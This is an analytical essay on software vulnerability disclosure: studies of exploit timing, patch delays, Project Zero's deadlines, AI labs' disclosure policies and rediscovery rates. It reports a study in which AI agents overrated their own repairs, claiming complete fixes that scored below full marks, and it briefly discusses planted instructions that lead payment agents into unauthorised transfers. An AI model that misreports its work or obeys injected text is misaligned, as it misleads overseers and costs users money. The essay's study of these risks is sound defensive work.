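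Suppose an attacker can try 1,000 systems at $1 each, a tenth of them have the flaw, and each success brings in $50. If nobody has patched, the attack is profitable as long as the exploit code costs less than $4,000. Once 60% have patched, that limit falls to $1,000, and at 80% the attack makes no profit even if the code is free. Publishing a flaw makes exploit code cheaper and alerts more attackers, but it also prompts users to protect themselves. A patch protects those who install it, but it can also show attackers where the flaw was. The model can't determine whether the protection outweighs the help to attackers, so the researchers turned to the data.

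Their main statistical results account for the time since publication and since the patch. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks. The first attack came on average 16 days after publication if a patch was released with the announcement, and 40 days after if it wasn't. The researchers infer that patches help attackers develop exploit code, and that attackers expect many users to be slow to install them.

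The evidence for the spike is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. The researchers also made a simpler comparison, in which they took the change in attacks from one period to the next and subtracted the change for flaws at a different stage. One entry in their printed table appears to have the wrong sign. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, and the researchers entered this as a rise of 1.96. Reversing that entry changes two of the three results:

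| Change in a flaw's status | Change in daily attacks, as printed | With the entry reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret flaw becomes public without a patch | +0.74 | about +0.25 |
| Public flaw gets a patch | −0.48 | about 0 |
| Secret flaw gets a patch and becomes public | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The last row, on the spike, doesn't depend on that entry. But its standard error is 0.20, so the increase of 0.25 could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the increase comes from the first interval, when attacks on the secret flaws happened to fall sharply while attacks on the patched ones hardly changed.

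The time-based results come from a separate calculation, so this error doesn't refute them. But the model predicts dozens of attacks a day on a published flaw, and the honeypots recorded less than one a day on average, so the direction of the results is more believable than their size. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang also point out that their sample was small, that honeypots probably attract too many trivial attacks and too few sophisticated ones, and that they counted attempts without knowing what damage those would have done.

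### As many attacks, but sooner

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used far more data in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They studied 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a company's network for signs of attack, at 960 firms that were clients of one American security company. Bhattacharya, who summarised the article for a university seminar, dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

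Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that discoverers had announced to everyone at once with flaws that had gone through limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster from firm to firm and reached more firms. A firm that hadn't yet been attacked was also more likely to suffer its first attack on any given day. But the attacks ended sooner, and their total number was about the same.

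*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier version of the research, found a slight decrease in the total volume of attacks and only a slight increase in the share of firms attacked. Both versions found that attacks came sooner, so that finding deserves more confidence than any claim about the total volume.

In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explain why they think the attacks ended early. Attackers give up on a method when it stops working and move on to another flaw. If they gave up sooner after full disclosure, defenders must have put countermeasures in place sooner, perhaps by installing a patch, adding a firewall rule or switching off the affected program.

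This inference is reasonable, but the researchers didn't observe the countermeasures directly. Attackers might also stop early because they started early and had already tried the targets that interested them. That would produce a shorter, more intense burst with the same total even if defenders had done nothing. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many attacks succeeded and when each firm protected itself, which can't be determined from the alerts.

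Ransbotham and Mitra describe their results as measuring a trade-off, in which full disclosure leads to earlier attacks but probably also to earlier defences, and they don't conclude that secrecy is better. They add that nobody can reliably tell well-meaning people about a flaw while keeping it from everyone else. Information leaks, corrections take time to reach users, and some attackers may have found the flaw already. Without public pressure, limited disclosure may also hide how urgent the problem is.

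They also don't recommend full disclosure for every flaw. According to the notes on rud.is, the speaker in 2011 told a questioner that the data didn't support this. The article for LSE Business Review also warns that poorer and less sophisticated users may suffer most. A company with security staff can act on an announcement the same day, while someone who set up a shopping agent by following a guide may never hear of it.

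Full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws became public at the same time. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose busy periods, when security staff must divide their attention. A discoverer who can choose the disclosure date might therefore help by avoiding a week with many other announcements.

### Attacks that raise no alert

This kind of intrusion detection system raises an alert when traffic matches a signature, so it misses attacks that have no signature yet. This affects the comparison between full and limited disclosure, because security companies can write a signature as soon as a flaw is fully disclosed, and their customers' systems then start to record attacks. While a flaw is kept private, attackers who already know about it may use it for weeks without setting off an alert.

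Some attacks that seemed to start sooner after full disclosure may therefore only have been detected sooner, which would make full disclosure look more harmful than it was. The bias could be small, because vendors sometimes give security companies the details in advance so that their signatures are ready by publication. Its size depends on when each signature came out relative to the first real attack, and alert data can't provide the date of an attack that triggered no alert.

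The honeypots partly avoid this problem. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang searched saved recordings, so a signature written after an attack could still identify it. This let them count attacks on flaws that were secret at the time. Their count would still miss any attack that never got a signature, and a loosely written signature might match a different attack.

Attacks on agents would be harder to count by either method. A network system can recognise a particular malformed request, but a planted instruction may be an ordinary sentence on an ordinary page. If security companies publish signatures for a few dozen known phrases, their alerts will show those phrases spreading and then disappearing, but not whether thieves have stopped or changed the wording. Counting unauthorised payments would be more reliable, although an agent's owner may not notice a $3 loss.

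### Many more disclosures without a visible rise in exploited flaws

A much newer study, Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that more publication always leads to more attacks. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk examined what happened when these companies began to disclose many more flaws.

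The Glasswing companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology companies, which had no access to the model. Yet attackers exploited no more of the Glasswing companies' flaws within three months of publication than before, about 6.5 a month. Researchers published exploit code for more of these flaws, roughly in proportion to the rise in disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return.

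The finding is only partly reassuring. Exploited flaws are so rare that the data can rule out a doubling in their number but not a moderate increase. Mosk also counts exploited flaws, not victims, so the count could stay the same even if attackers robbed more people through each flaw. Most importantly, vendors normally publish flaws in their own products when a fix is ready, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of announcing a flaw that nobody has repaired.

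The records of exploitation also depend on who is looking for attacks. The first public evidence that a flaw had been exploited typically appeared on the day of publication for the Glasswing companies, but took a median of 175 days for the Chinese companies, many of whose exploited flaws were in routers and cameras. Mosk attributes the difference partly to slower detection and repeats the analysis with 26 large companies outside China. Evidence of attacks on those companies' flaws appears about as quickly as it does for the Glasswing companies. Comparisons of thefts from agents will have the same problem, because thefts on public blockchains are visible within seconds, while fraudulent card payments may never become public.

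### An attacker's profits when the target is a wallet

Agents differ from ordinary software in two parts of the formula for an attacker's profits. The gain from a successful attack is higher and more certain, because the money goes straight to the thief, who doesn't have to find a buyer for stolen data. A working attack may also cost less, since an injection is mostly plain language. Both differences make it more dangerous to publish an attack before owners can protect themselves. They also make thieves less likely to ignore nearly all published methods, the way attackers ignored most of the flaws that Mosk counted.

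A hosted service such as Bankr can protect all its users in a day. With a toolkit such as AgentKit, the share of protected users rises slowly, as it did on ordinary computers in 2003. If patches do teach attackers about secret flaws, a toolkit's developers gain little by releasing a fix without explanation, because skilled thieves can study the new code while owners have no reason to hurry to install it. A plain notice with the release would give owners a reason to hurry and tell skilled thieves little they couldn't work out themselves.

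The defensive benefit that Mitra and Ransbotham inferred depends on having countermeasures that work. In 2006 a security company could write one signature and send it to all its clients. Signatures work poorly against injections, but payment caps and lists of approved recipients work regardless of an injection's wording. A notice that omits the wording might therefore speed up defence nearly as much as full publication would, while speeding up attacks less, if agents' owners act on it.

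Full disclosure could change how much thieves take even if it leaves the total number of attacks unchanged. Suppose a hundred wallets hold $1,000 each, and their owners would all set a $50 daily limit within a month of hearing about an attack. If each wallet is attacked once in the first week, when ten owners have set limits, thieves take up to $90,500. If each is attacked once after the month is over, they take at most $5,000. Alerts would show a hundred attacks in both cases. For irreversible payments, the useful measurement is how many owners have limits in place when the first attacks arrive, and neither the honeypots nor the 960 firms could provide it.

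## Exploit code before the patch, and how fast attackers now move

Kenna Security sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and it could see when its customers fixed them. It commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a data research firm, to compare those dates with records of attacks. The firewall maker Fortinet was the largest source of those records. Two of the resulting reports examine what happens when someone publishes exploit code before the vendor releases a patch.

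### Three claims about early exploit code

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) covers 473 flaws published in 2019 that attackers later exploited, out of more than 18,000 published that year. Companies patched half of the affected machines about a month after a fix was released, and 80% after about five months. Attacks took about two and a half months to reach half of the organisations they would eventually reach. When exploit code appeared before the patch, attacks came 47 days earlier on average.

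The institute offered three possible explanations. Early exploit code might persuade companies to patch sooner. It might help security companies write detection signatures sooner, so that their sensors merely detected attacks earlier. Or it might help attackers start sooner.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) tests all three with almost 60,000 flaws and repair records from nearly 500 organisations. In this larger set, attacks came 98 days earlier when exploit code preceded the patch. The institute warns readers not to dwell on the difference between 47 and 98, because the gap widens the longer researchers track the flaws.

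Exploit code that came out before the patch did not speed up repairs. In the first year after a flaw became public, companies took an average of 63 days to repair it if the code came first and 53 days if the patch did. The difference was 15 days when measured by the time until half of the affected machines were safe.

Detection didn't get faster either. Security companies released signatures sooner when the patch came first, perhaps because they had coordinated with the discoverer and the vendor. For 17% of flaws, sensors recorded the first attack on the day a signature came out, which suggests some attacks had gone unnoticed until then. But that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all attack activity. An even spread over the two years of the study would put about 0.14% on any one day, so there was hardly a spike.

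The institute could not reject the remaining claim, that early code helps attackers. Besides the 98 days, it pointed out that exploited flaws with public exploit code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. It concluded that releasing exploit code before a patch helps attackers more than defenders.

### Why the attacks might have come sooner anyway

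The 98-day figure depends on where the count begins. Suppose two flaws become public on the same day, and attacks on both begin 40 days later. The first flaw gets a patch immediately and exploit code on day 10. The second gets exploit code immediately and a patch on day 60. Attacks on the first flaw begin 40 days after its patch, and attacks on the second begin 20 days before its patch. Counting from the patch makes the second attack look 60 days earlier, although both began 40 days after the flaws became public.

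The Cyentia Institute timed attacks from the patch's release but repairs from the flaw's publication. A late patch therefore makes attacks look early and repairs look slow, even if the exploit code has no effect. Patches probably did come later in the group where the code came first, since that is partly how the institute defined the group. The result on repairs has some independent support, because the institute's 2020 report timed repairs from the patch and also found them slower when exploit code came out early. The result on attacks, which has no such support, still describes a real danger to companies waiting for a patch, but it can't show how much of that danger the exploit code caused.

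Selection is also a problem, because attackers and people who write exploit code both prefer flaws that are easy to use or affect popular products. Such flaws might attract early attacks even if nobody published any code. In the 2020 data, attackers had used about a fifth of the flaws before exploit code became public, so some people may have written code because attacks were already under way.

Exploit code often appears around the day of the patch. The institute's 2020 report attributes this to a general realisation that the flaw is important, not to the patch itself. The same realisation could lead to both early code and early attacks. The institute said then that it needed to account for such factors. A year later it wrote that it had "ruled out all other hypotheses", but it had tested only the two rival explanations it had proposed itself. A better test would compare flaws of similar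 difficulty in similar products that differ only in when the exploit code came out.

The comparison between flaws with and without public exploit code is even more prone to selection bias, and it doesn't measure timing. By the institute's figures, attackers used about one in five flaws that had public exploit code and about one in forty that didn't. Yet about two thirds of the flaws they used had no known public exploit code, so attackers can often do without it.

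Mandiant, Google's incident response business, analysed 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and that attackers had used. It found no consistent relationship between the release of exploit code and the start of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Of the flaws from that year with public exploit code, 72% had no known attacks. The difficulty of exploiting a flaw seemed to matter more. Attackers quickly took up published code for a simple flaw in a WordPress payments plug-in. A flaw in Fortinet's remote access software also attracted code and immediate attention, but attackers took much longer to use it because they had to get past several layers of protection.

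A working prompt injection is probably more like the plug-in flaw, because it takes little skill to copy. Mandiant's result is therefore less reassuring about publishing an attack text than about publishing exploit code for ordinary software in general.

Kenna had a commercial interest in the institute's conclusion that exploit code matters. The 2021 report advises companies to track releases of exploit code continuously and repair the affected flaws first, which is close to what Kenna's product does. Kenna had less to gain from whether the code came before or after the patch, and the institute carried out the analysis separately. However, Kenna supplied the repair data, and the sample included only customers that actively used its product, so an ordinary small business probably takes longer to repair flaws.

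The institute also went too far in treating its repair figures as evidence that early exploit code doesn't make vendors release patches sooner. Those figures record when customers installed patches, not when vendors released them. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied vendors and found that public disclosure did speed up their releases. Both findings could be correct, since vendors may release patches sooner without customers installing them any sooner.

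Even so, neither of the institute's reports found any benefit to defenders that would offset a possible gain to attackers. That is a fairly good reason to hold back working exploit code until a patch is out, even if the effect is much smaller than 98 days.

### How an average falls below zero

Mandiant's time to exploit is the average number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice president Jurgen Kutscher (2026) takes the latest figure to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

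Suppose attackers use five flaws in a year, striking 60, 20 and 5 days before the patch in three cases and 10 and 40 days after it in the other two. On average, they strike seven days before the patch. If the earliest attack had begun 10 days before the patch instead of 60, the average would be three days after it, even though attackers would still have struck before the patch in three of the five cases. Similarly, Mandiant's average for 2023 was five days after the patch, even though attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws before a patch existed.

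The average time to exploit covers only flaws that someone has attacked. Attackers will most likely never use a newly found flaw, so its discoverer shouldn't infer from the average that they will probably reach it a week before the patch.

The fall from 63 days to minus 7 is also weak evidence of whether publication has become more dangerous. Someone who attacks a flaw before the vendor knows about it didn't learn of it from a public report. If such attacks make up a growing share of the total, the average falls even if attackers take as long as before to exploit published flaws. Kutscher doesn't attribute the speed to AI either, writing that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

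Publication can still make a secret attack much worse. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The secret attacks had lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The rise is so steep partly because a secret attack may start with a few carefully chosen victims. Even so, a discoverer can't assume publication will do no further harm just because one attacker already has the method. This is consistent with Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that full and limited disclosure led to about the same number of attacks, because both end in publication.

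Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, advise against using a single average because it mixes flaws that attackers used before the patch with flaws they used afterwards. They searched public records for the patch and attack dates of 3,758 exploited flaws, but found a patch date for only 590. After they excluded unreliable pairs of dates, 59 flaws had an attack recorded before the patch, by a median of 7.6 days, and 307 had a patch recorded before the attack, by a median of 188 days.

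The resemblance between 7.6 days and Mandiant's minus 7 is a coincidence. Most attack dates in the public records are the days a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, and the first attack may have come much earlier. One data source had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which produced 40% of the attack dates in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt. A researcher who missed that error would have concluded that attacks begin as soon as someone releases exploit code.

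### Most flaws attract no known attack

The security company VulnCheck keeps a wider count of exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the number recorded in the same period. The ratio had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. It fell because recorded flaws rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while newly exploited ones rose by only 10%.

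The 1.4% is a ratio between two counts. Many of the 495 flaws became public in earlier years, and attackers will eventually use more of this year's flaws. The number they used within 31 days of publication is a better guide to the immediate effect of publishing more. That number has barely changed. It was roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

For 23% of the 495, the first evidence of an attack came on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. But the median time from publication to first evidence also fell, from 120 days to 80.

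A median of 80 days and an average of minus 7 can both be right, because VulnCheck counts from publication and Mandiant from the patch, and a few very early attacks can lower an average without moving a median. The two companies also watch different attackers. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's data are in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plug-ins, whereas Mandiant investigates break-ins at large organisations, including espionage.

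By VulnCheck's ratios, attackers would use about 14 of every 1,000 newly recorded flaws, about three of them by the day of publication. A warning or patch still has time to reach users before attackers use the other 11. The discoverer usually can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will use, so publishing exploit code for every flaw would occasionally do great harm, though most of the time it would do none.

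### How long companies take to install a patch

Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 13,000 organisations and concentrates on flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited by attackers. CyberScoop reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch one of these flaws in 2025, up from 32 a year earlier. They fully patched only 26% of them, down from 38%.

The problem seems to be volume. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes data that the security company Qualys gave Verizon, in which each flaw on each machine counts separately. The number of such cases rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. The median time from finding a case to closing it held steady at nine days, but 35% were still open four weeks after the government listed the flaw, compared with 27% the year before. Companies can therefore fix many machines within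 days and still take weeks to reach the last one. (Qualys recommends automating the work and sells products for doing so.)

Automatic updates help companies patch much faster. In the Cyentia Institute's 2021 data, companies took about 22 days to repair half of the flaws in Google's and Microsoft's products and about 900 days to repair half of those in Linux and SAP software. The institute credits Google's and Microsoft's frequent automatic updates and their well-established arrangements for coordinated disclosure.

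These delays are the best argument for keeping exploit code private for a while after the patch is out, as the institute recommends. They matter most for flaws in agent toolkits, because each user has to install the new release. If a discoverer publishes a working attack text on the day of that release, most of the affected wallets will probably still be exposed.

### AI systems as attackers and repairers

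The Cyentia figures date from a time when people had to write most exploit code. In October 2026, Heldt, Turk and colleagues measured how well AI agents could attack and repair software without human help (*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*). They used mainly private flaws, because an agent working on a public one may find the published attack or fix. Their five test environments included real flaws that they had reported to vendors but that were still unpatched. One environment was a protocol variant they had built.

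For each environment, seven combinations of a model and a harness tried both to exploit the flaw and to repair it, with up to three hours per attempt. Ordinary code graded the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit:

| Private environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

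Attack scores were higher in three environments and repair scores in two. The size of each gap means little because the scores are on different scales: a repair has to stop the attack and also keep the program working. Results also varied by model, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, and GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 0.13 and 0.23.

Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public, giving them a diagnostic report of the crash that each flaw causes. The systems reproduced the fault in 161 to 201 cases and repaired it in 120 to 178. Triggering a fault is easier than taking over a computer, and the models may have seen some of these flaws in training. Still, a crash report contains much less than exploit code, and even the weakest system reproduced the fault in 77% of cases. Withholding exploit code probably delays a capable attacker less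 than it did in 2020, and publishing a detailed technical description may now help attackers nearly as much as publishing the code.

Repairs often failed once the attacker had another turn. Attacking agents won 115 of the 117 rounds in which they could read a defending agent's code change before responding. That count includes repairs that broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so it doesn't mean that attackers got past 115 sound patches. In a separate analysis of states in which the original attack no longer worked, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524, some of them unfinished repairs.

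The agents also often overrated their own repairs. In nine of the 12 cases where an agent said it had completely fixed a private flaw, the fix scored below full marks. A vendor that relies on AI for patches therefore needs to test them against more than the attack the discoverer sent.

Details in a private report may help with the repair. When the researchers told agents where in the code to look, repair scores rose in three of the five environments and stayed the same in the other two.

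Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, so the results may not hold for software in general. They tested agents working alone, and a skilled person working with an agent might gain more on either side. Both sides also had access to similar models, which isn't always true outside a laboratory. The companies in Project Glasswing, for example, had a stronger model than the public did. Mosk found that the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese companies. Mosk thinks the Glasswing companies were finding flaws before attackers could.

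But much of that fall reflects the companies' extra disclosures, since the number of exploited flaws hardly changed. If the companies were finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number exploited should eventually fall too. Mosk's data cover only the first months of the programme, which is too short to tell.

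## Ninety-day deadlines and flaws that several people find

Withholding exploit code until a patch is out helps users only if the vendor writes the patch. Many people who find flaws therefore attach a deadline to their private report, often 90 days, and publish the details when it expires even if no fix exists. The deadline is a compromise that gives the vendor a period of secrecy but still puts it under some of the pressure that immediate full disclosure would create.

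### Why vendors patch too late

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) worked out when a deadline helps in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a vendor chooses the day on which it will release a patch. A faster patch costs more to produce, but each day of delay exposes users to attack. In simplified notation, the vendor picks the day t that minimises

C(t) + s × L(t)

where C(t) is the cost of having a patch ready by day t, L(t) is what users lose to attackers until then, and s is the share of those losses that the vendor bears, for example through lost sales. If s were 1, the vendor would choose the cheapest day for everyone. Because s is smaller, delay costs the vendor less than it costs everyone together, and the patch comes too late.

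Suppose a patch costs $900,000 divided by the number of days the vendor takes to make it, so a 30-day patch costs $30,000 and a 90-day patch costs $10,000. While the flaw is secret, attackers who find it independently cost users an average of $1,000 a day. While it is public and unpatched, users lose $10,000 a day. The vendor bears a ninth of the losses, and everyone installs the patch immediately.

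| Discoverer publishes | Vendor patches | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after the patch | Day 90 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| On day 30 | Day 30 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| On day 10 | Day 28 | $32,000 | $190,000 | $222,000 |

The vendor meets the 30-day deadline because delaying the patch a day past it would save slightly less than $1,000 and cost about $1,100. It misses the 10-day deadline because a patch that fast would cost $90,000, and anyone can then exploit the flaw for 18 days. A deadline that is too short can therefore do more harm than no deadline. Real discoverers don't know these costs, so a standard period such as 90 days is a guess applied to very different vendors.

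### Project Zero's changing rules

The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Project Zero (2019) explains that, before adopting the deadline, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

In February 2015 Google reported that vendors had fixed 154 flaws, 85% of them within 90 days. That figure left out flaws that were still open, but the later record includes them. By July 2025 Google's team had recorded 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch available.

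Large vendors can evidently meet a ninety-day deadline most of the time. How long they would have taken without one is less clear, though Project Zero says one vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years. Some of that gain may come from delaying fixes for other flaws, since the team acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports before those without a deadline.

In 2021 Project Zero added 30 days for users to install the patch. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a vendor patches on day 47 and the details come out on day 77. A vendor that had no patch by day 90 could get up to 14 days' grace if one was nearly ready. Otherwise the team published at once.

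The next change came in July 2025, when Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of each report. The maker of a chip or a driver may finish a fix long before the phone companies that use the part pass it on. Early notice lets those companies prepare. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it contains no technical details.

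Project Zero (2025) lists 37 flaws with a recorded fix time, with a median of 75 days. Ten took between 89 and 103 days, as the model would predict for vendors that use all the time they have. Eight of those ten were Microsoft's, though, so its monthly release schedule may explain some of the clustering. The trial was meant to make the delay before a fix reaches users easier to see, but for about half of the 37 flaws, the team doesn't know when the fix first reached a user's device.

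On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and the grace period. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models make attackers more likely to find the same flaw during an embargo. They also let attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after the patch mostly creates a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero now publishes the details a fixed number of days after the report, whatever the vendor has done. The period is 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028.

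| Patch arrives | Old rule publishes | 90-day rule | 60-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

For now, a quick vendor's users get more time than before, and only slow vendors lose time. The later steps are much harsher. At the speed vendors fixed flaws in 2025, 27 of the 37 flaws would have become public before a fix under the 60-day rule, and 34 under the 30-day rule.

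Project Zero expects vendors to fix flaws faster, and it chose a gradual schedule after consulting them. Some vendors had warned that they might stop trying if they couldn't meet a deadline. Others feared having to fix Project Zero's findings before more severe flaws that someone else had reported. In response to a related point, Silvanovich says that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not whether attackers find it.

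### Policies of the AI companies that find flaws

OpenAI also looks for flaws in other people's software, and it sets no deadline for disclosing them. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says this is because the company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take maintainers longer to repair. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. The exceptions are broad and include evidence of active attacks, a vendor that doesn't respond or hasn't acted diligently, and a public interest in disclosure.

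A vendor that receives such a report still has some reason to hurry, because OpenAI may lose patience. But the vendor can't tell when that will happen, and in the model vendors respond to the consequences of missing a specific date. The policy suits a volunteer working steadily on a difficult repair better than it suits a company that ignores reports. OpenAI and Project Zero drew opposite conclusions about time from the same development, the large number of flaws found by AI. OpenAI focused mainly on how long repairs take, while Project Zero, more than a year later, focused mainly on how soon attacks begin.

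Anthropic has moved closer to Project Zero's policy. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens Anthropic's 90-day target to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether attackers need those details once they have the patch.

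Vendors also have less reason to take a deadline seriously if the discoverer has let earlier ones pass. In June 2026, VulnCheck, a company that counts exploited flaws, noticed that ten of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit.

### What silence is worth

All of these policies depend on rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw. A vendor can take its time fixing a flaw that nobody else will find, because keeping it secret doesn't harm users. But if a thief will find the flaw next week, the embargo protects users only until then, and afterward it only keeps them from learning of the danger.

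In the example above, a secret flaw costs users $1,000 a day because of rediscovery. If language models raised that to $4,000, the best day for a patch would move from day 30 to day 15. But a 15-day deadline wouldn't produce a patch on day 15, because the vendor would still find it cheapest to finish on day 28. A shorter deadline works only if repairs become cheaper or vendors bear more of the losses. This is a good argument for Project Zero's decision to go slowly.

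Before 2017 there was little data on rediscovery, which is when different people independently find the same flaw. In a Cambridge dissertation on software security, Ozment called the evidence that it occurs strong but anecdotal. Two studies in 2017 produced quite different numbers.

Lillian Ablon and Timothy Bogart of the research organisation RAND obtained a collection of more than 200 flaws that their owners had kept secret. They estimated a 5.7% chance per year that someone else would find and disclose a given flaw, CyberScoop reports. The chance was below 1% for the first 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, and the average exploit in the collection lasted 6.9 years.

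In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7% of the flaws in their data had more than one discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. In both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. An earlier version, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), used more than 4,300 flaws and put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%.

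Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defines a collision as a flaw that others both discover and disclose. If a second spy agency found one of RAND's flaws and kept quiet, the flaw would count as undiscovered. Herr and colleagues counted separate discoveries in popular products, where many researchers search the same code at once and a second private report to the vendor is enough to reveal a duplicate. RAND's flaws may also have been unusually hard to find, since their owners wanted them to last.

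Neither study measured the chance that a thief finds the same flaw, which a discoverer would most like to know. Even in Android, nearly four in five flaws had only one known discoverer, and publishing them all early would have shown attackers many flaws they might never have found.

### The argument on the oss-security list

Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, told oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, that his projects were receiving a flood of reports from people using language models. He was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any flaw reported this way, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also worried that the companies running the models might train on what users typed, so that a model could later reveal a flaw that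 was still secret to someone else.

Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, answered the same day. He thought training was too slow to matter much, since the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days. On the main question, he wanted to know how much the discovery had cost. Almost anyone can find a flaw that a small model finds on a home computer, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing may stay hidden for some time. He added that ending an embargo interrupts the maintainers without getting a fix written, and that they should drop everything only in a real emergency.

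Dahlman's distinction seems better than Stanley's rule, though costs are falling quickly and a discoverer who spent a lot may have searched inefficiently. Maintainers could ask that each report name the model used and the approximate cost, which would help them judge how long the flaw is likely to stay secret.

In May, ROI AI (2026), a company writing from its sales address, argued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that making reports public is careless because it puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that keeping a flaw secret also takes work and can delay the patch. When someone else runs the same tool, the maintainers may get only a duplicate report, but if that person is a criminal, attacks begin while the flaw is still being kept secret. ROI AI said it had sent one large project about a dozen reports and heard of no duplicates. Bachmeyer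 thought this was weak evidence, because the maintainers might have stopped answering such reports.

Alan Coopersmith, another participant, pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's address system, who seemed to agree with Stanley. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, has partly adopted this approach. Since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*. This is a sensible place to start because, although severity may not affect who finds a flaw, as Silvanovich argues, users lose less from a less severe flaw if everyone finds it.

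### Thousands of reports, few repairs

Shorter deadlines work only if someone can do the repairs. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, many of them found by Claude Mythos Preview. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects. Maintainers had released patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217, only 15 more than in September. According to Cornelißen, 217 is the number of entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which a patch has appeared. VulnCheck counts another 4,866 that had gone to maintainers but were not yet marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, makes the record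 look far worse by comparing the 217 with all 37,966 findings, most of which are candidates that no outside firm has reviewed and no maintainer has received.

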